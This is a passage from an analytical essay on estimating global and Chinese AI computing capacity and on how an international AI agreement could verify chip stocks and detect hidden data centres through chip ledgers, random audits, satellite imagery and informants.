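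Errors that affect many sites in the same direction do not cancel out. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time, so a mistake about one company can affect all its sites. On 6 November 2026 it revised its assumptions about two Huawei campuses. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for one of them, Wuhu, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power changed only from 199 to 197 MW. The old estimate assumed about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, while the new one assumes a mixture of Huawei chips and Nvidia H20s.

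Another risk is counting buildings that aren't for AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed five buildings and a tent from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus after an industry expert said they did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. This cut its estimate of the campus's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100 equivalents.

The sales total has large errors and is not fully independent of the site data, because its Trainium estimate is based partly on Amazon's campuses. If Epoch AI overestimated the capacity of those campuses, the site total and the sales total could both be too high, and part of the error would cancel out in the coverage figure.

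#### What is missing

At 45% coverage, about 18 million H100e are outside the directory. They would fill roughly 150 sites of 100 MW if all the chips were GB200s, or 265 if they were H100s. SemiAnalysis's paid database tracks about 5,000 data centres, so there are plenty of buildings that could hold them.

Much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, though their owners may have since installed newer chips. The five big cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI computing capacity, have many older data centres that could house it.

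How companies use AI chips also suggests that many are outside the famous campuses. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity does not go to the leading model developers. Chips are also used for advertising, recommendations and ordinary cloud computing, which rarely require 100,000 of them in one place.

Coverage is also poorer outside the United States. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, Huawei's two campuses and two sites in Ulanqab together have about 435,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. The rest must be in smaller, older or less well-known sites.

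### China: matching totals

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated China's computing capacity in 2026 by adding up the ways in which Chinese companies can obtain chips.

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
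| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part because the sellers are public companies. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China make up nearly half of this category. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed chips.

Rentals are the largest and least certain part of China's total. Zakaria gave a range for each known project, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the lower figure more likely if press reports are accurate. Using these limits instead would make China's total 2.5 million or 10.8 million.

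ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, by Nick Corvino, worked backwards from AI use and also came to 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and did not share their results until both had finished. Zakaria wrote that the match suggested they might be on the right track, while Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

#### How much the match proves

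The two totals measure slightly different things. Over a third of Zakaria's total is rented capacity abroad. Corvino estimated the work that Chinese AI systems do, some of which may run on rented chips, and converted it to a number of chips by assuming that only 20% of the chips China had bought were working at any moment. Such low utilisation may be plausible for chips in warehouses or half-finished clusters, but few companies would rent a GPU by the hour and leave it idle 80% of the time. Without rentals, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million. To match that, Corvino would have needed to assume 31% utilisation, just above his range of 10–30%.

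The 20% may also depend on earlier supply estimates, since Corvino took it partly from other people's figures. To estimate what share of a country's chips are working, they would have needed a rough idea of how many chips it has. If they started from a total of 2 or 3 million, dividing by their utilisation rate would return a number close to that total. Nobody has shown that this happened, but analysts who work separately can still rely on the same assumption.

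The match is also closer than the methods justify, and was largely luck. Zakaria was confident only that the estimates were correct to within an order of magnitude. If both estimates were equally likely to fall anywhere in the same tenfold range, they would come within 5% of each other only about 4% of the time.

Corvino's method can also give a very different answer. A ChinaTalk reader calculated that processing the official Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100e. This follows from Corvino's own rate for business customers, but his estimate for all inference was only 237,000 H100e. The official figure may include many cached tokens, as DeepSeek's did, but the demand-side total still depends heavily on which usage figures the analyst chooses.

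#### The official figure

According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If this means dense 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The industry ministry's figure for June 2026 equals 2.2 million on the same assumption.

| China's capacity | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supply side, including rentals abroad | 2.8 million |
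| Demand side | 2.8 million |
| Supply side, chips in China only | 1.8 million |
| Supply side, without diverted or rented chips | 1.4 million |
| Official, end of 2025 | 1.6 million |
| Official, June 2026 | 2.2 million |

The official total should normally include only data centres in China, so it should be compared with the supply-side figure of 1.8 million. The official figure for the end of 2025 is 12% lower. It falls between the supply-side totals with and without diverted chips, which is consistent with operators reporting some of those chips and hiding others.

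This match is more informative than the one between ChinaTalk's two estimates because Chinese officials get their figures from data centres, while Zakaria used company accounts, analysts' estimates and reports of diversion. Their likely errors also differ, because local officials have reasons to exaggerate and operators have reasons to hide diverted chips. But if the official figure used advertised speeds with sparsity, it would equal only 0.8 million H100e, and the two estimates would no longer match. The evidence for one or two million chips' worth of capacity in China is much stronger than the evidence for 1.8 million in particular.

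Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million H100e in China. This total is barely independent of Zakaria's, because he took most of his figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI's data. An error in that data would affect both totals.

#### When agreement counts

A simple calculation shows how much a second source can add. Suppose that China has either 1.4 million or 2.8 million H100e and that both are equally likely at the outset. A method that picks the right figure 70% of the time gives 2.8 million, so there is now a 70% chance that 2.8 million is right. If a second method is equally good, has unrelated errors and gives the same answer, the chance rises to

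0.7 × 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

The chance stays at 70% if the second analyst copied the first one's answer or the assumption that determined it, or if the second source is an official who would have announced the higher figure in either case. A separate method that is right only 55% of the time raises the chance to just 74%, and the demand-side estimate may be less reliable than that. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources' errors are unrelated and their incentives would have let them report a different figure.

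Disagreements between sources with different incentives can also be informative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler may well want to hide restricted chips from Malaysian officials, but a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $34,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 GPUs, roughly a fifth of the institute's estimate of all chips diverted to China in those two years. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but customs records are a separate source from the journalists and prosecutors on whom the diversion estimates mainly depend.

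## Finding capacity that someone wants to hide

Checks such as comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade figures need at least one honest source, and there might be none under an international agreement to limit AI. A government that wanted to exceed the limits could have its companies, customs service and utilities all report consistent false figures, and outsiders could no longer detect the deception by comparing them.

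Several research groups have proposed such agreements, or ways to check compliance with them. One of the strictest proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. It would also require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

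Much of the evidence about today's data centres depends on their owners not minding attention. As far as anyone knows, even the sites missing from Epoch AI's directory mostly belong to owners who are making no special effort to hide them, so the directory's 45% coverage is weak evidence of how well anyone could find a secret site.

### The chip ledger

Instead of searching for buildings, inspectors could start from the factories and subtract every chip they can find:

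unexplained chips = chips made − chips inspected at declared sites − chips verifiably destroyed

Suppose that makers' records show 40 million H100e, roughly what Epoch AI's sales data and growth rate imply for early November 2026. Inspectors find 38.6 million at declared sites, and owners can prove that they destroyed another million. The remaining 400,000 H100e are only 1% of production, but they exceed the 276,000 in Colossus 1. The subtraction doesn't show whether they are in transit, in a scrapyard that kept no records, or in a secret data centre.

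A mistake in the production figure has the same effect as missing chips.

| Error in the ledger | H100e, out of 40 million | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.8 million | About ten times Colossus 1 |
| 1% | 400,000 | 1.4 times Colossus 1 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | Four sites of 10,000 H100e |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 250 clusters of 16 H100e |

The 7% in the first row is the gap between Epoch AI's revenue model and Nvidia's own count. That is good for market research but useless for a ledger, which would need the makers' records of individual chips. Even a constant percentage error would hide more capacity each year. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, 1% of it would be a million H100e by late 2027.

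Estimates for a single country are much less precise. ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports, diverted chips and Chinese-designed chips add up to between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e inside China. If China declared 1.5 million H100e and inspectors confirmed all of it, the hidden capacity could still be anywhere from zero to 1.5 million H100e. The upper figure is more than Epoch AI's early-November estimate for Colossus 2. The extremes are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But even ChinaTalk's central figure of 1.8 million would leave 300,000 H100e unaccounted for.

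In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use a similar subtraction to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They start from Epoch AI's figures, which assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to named companies. (They call these "chips", but the unit is H100e.) They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million H100e as a rough upper limit.

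This limit is weak because the share that investigators could trace is a guess, and total sales have roughly doubled since the period these figures describe. More importantly, Epoch AI assigns chips to companies using accounts and analysts' reports, not by inspecting the chips. A government could hide chips that belong to a named company, and the unassigned remainder would not include them.

### New production and existing stock

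A register is easiest to keep for chips that have not yet been made. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose registering each powerful chip when it is made and recording every later transfer. They say this would be difficult because factories make millions of chips a year and the chips are easy to move. They also warn that the register could become merely symbolic without regular audits.

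Auditors would not have to check every chip. If they check each registered chip with probability p, and n chips are missing, then

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use this formula for a related problem, testing new devices for tampering. If auditors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 10% chance of noticing when 100 chips are missing, a 63% chance when 1,000 are missing, and an over 99% chance when 5,000 are missing. This supports the claim in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that random audits would probably catch a large diversion. That paper also proposes holding the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each seller a reason to check its customers.

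The formula assumes that auditors can choose individual chips at random and identify them reliably. Location reports from the chips themselves could reduce the number of visits, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that chips would need better protection against tampering first. Auditors also choose only from the register, so they will not ask to see a chip that was never registered.

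Registering chips at the factory is plausible because the industry is so concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, but they leave out Huawei's Chinese suppliers, SMIC and CXMT. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is small compared with Nvidia's, but it would fill 88 sites of 10,000 H100e each. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories, because outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

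Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on makers' records and any government registers. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI's estimate that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity supports this expectation. But they give no figure for "very high", and a census with 99% coverage would miss 400,000 H100e, compared with 40,000 at 99.9%. They also concede that a government could press companies to falsify their records.

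Diverted chips in China would be the hardest for a census to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are between 100,000 and a million H100s, somewhat below Epoch AI's range. Makers' records help little once a chip has passed through several dealers, and its owner may fear punishment for declaring it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay owners to bring their chips into monitored sites. This might persuade a company that wants to stay out of trouble, but not a government that wants to keep chips in reserve.

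The existing stock would matter less each year if production kept growing. If the world's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips that existed when the agreement began would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. If the agreement also limited production, their share would fall more slowly. The stricter the limit, the longer an incomplete census would remain a problem.

### Tracking chips or finding data centres

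Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than data centres. They expect developers to get better at training one model across many separate sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. Each of the 20 would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size.

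Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to see but doesn't shrink the gap in the ledger, since 20 sites of 5,000 chips leave the same gap of 100,000 as a single campus. It may even widen the gap, because a developer would need more chips for the same result if training across sites is less efficient. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds in a simulation that such training is feasible but less efficient. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so its result for the largest scale is still a forecast.

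Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centres have nothing to do with AI, citing a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre electricity went to other uses. AI's share has probably grown, but the rough calculation from chip sales still put it at no more than 29% in 2025. If inspectors visited every large data centre, most visits would be wasted, and governments would resist opening the ones that run classified networks. Tracking chips avoids that conflict only if governments keep AI chips out of those data centres, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.

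More efficient algorithms make a dangerous site smaller and harder to see, and they also make smaller errors in the ledger dangerous. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 H100e today would need about 10,000 in two years. A ledger that is accurate to 0.1% of 40 million H100e, or 40,000, can rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 but not one of 10,000.

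Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Better algorithms also help those with the most chips, so the models built by those with the most chips should stay ahead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that it will probably be enough to control the most advanced systems of the day. That would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, who want to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of capability. They would have to lower their limits as algorithms improved.

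Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking both chips and data centres, with chips first, so the dispute is narrower than a choice between the two. They think watching data centres may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where companies mostly obey the law. Searching for sites is also the only way to check a chip ledger that starts with false figures.

### How small a site images can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an agreement into three tasks: keeping declared sites within the rules, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden sites. They argue that the search for hidden sites will fail first as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. They put the limit for satellite images at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, because the cooling equipment of a smaller data centre doesn't look unusual.

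| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | No estimate |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

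The counts come from a study that Pilz and Heim published in July 2023, before most of the AI building boom. The first is a 70% confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought even then that it was probably too low, because it missed many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. They also counted only data centres, but cryptocurrency mines draw power around the clock too. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

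The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes largely from one open-source program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, which includes Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

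The conversion from megawatts to H100e also depends on the chips. With Huawei's 910Cs, 10 MW of IT power would support only about 5,200 H100e. A country that relied on Huawei's chips would need more power and therefore a more visible site for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so this advantage for inspectors will fade.

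Recognising a data centre in a picture is also much easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose there are 100,000 buildings of a suitable size, ten of which are secret data centres, and a program flags all ten but also 1% of the others. Inspectors would have about 1,010 addresses to visit, and 99% of the visits would be wasted. Checking those addresses against electricity records would leave only about ten false alarms, if the records also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings and the two kinds of error were unrelated. Foreign inspectors can buy images without permission but would need the utility's cooperation to get the records.

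All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide capacity. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. This is a judgement, and they describe their own treatment of concealment as under-investigated.

Their claim that the search for sites fails *first* also depends on how well the other two tasks go. They assume that inspectors have full access to declared sites and that somebody tracks every new chip, and they leave out legal and political obstacles. If factories produced 25 million H100e a year and one in a thousand went missing from the register, 25,000 H100e would go untracked each year, so at a threshold of 16 H100e the tracking of new chips would already have failed.

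### Informants, intelligence and inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that one can catch what another misses. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely mostly on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The paper treats satellite images, information from suppliers and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

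Few of the six layers help with chips that somebody hid before the agreement began. Sensors and recording devices work only where inspectors can install them. Baker and colleagues also propose servers that run only with authorisation, and a record of each chip's owners from the factory onward. The servers require new or modified equipment, and Baker and colleagues describe existing chips as a challenge for the ownership record. For an old, hidden cluster, that leaves mainly the three layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues also expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

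Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If, for illustration, each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. But a secret state project would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so their chances of reporting would probably not be independent. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

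Intelligence services have the best record in a comparable field, the search for hidden nuclear sites. Aarne and Petrie note that these services have identified undeclared sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate. Intelligence services can watch researchers, suppliers and suspicious companies as well as buildings, and they don't need the other side's consent. But the public can't judge how well they would find AI chips, and other countries often can't check what they report. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could exaggerate its findings.

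Inspections can settle such a dispute, since a large data centre is obvious to anyone who gets inside, but inspectors first need an address and permission to enter. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear agreements. This would put pressure on a government hiding computing capacity, but also on one protecting an unrelated military secret.

Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. Their timetable roughly follows how long a cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

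| Size of cluster | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

They rate satellite images as very useful for the first group, somewhat useful for the second and of no use for the other two, where they would rely on declarations, sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. The ratings are their own judgement and are not entirely consistent. For small clusters, they rate sales records as more useful to foreign inspectors, who might see only samples, than to national authorities, who have the complete files.
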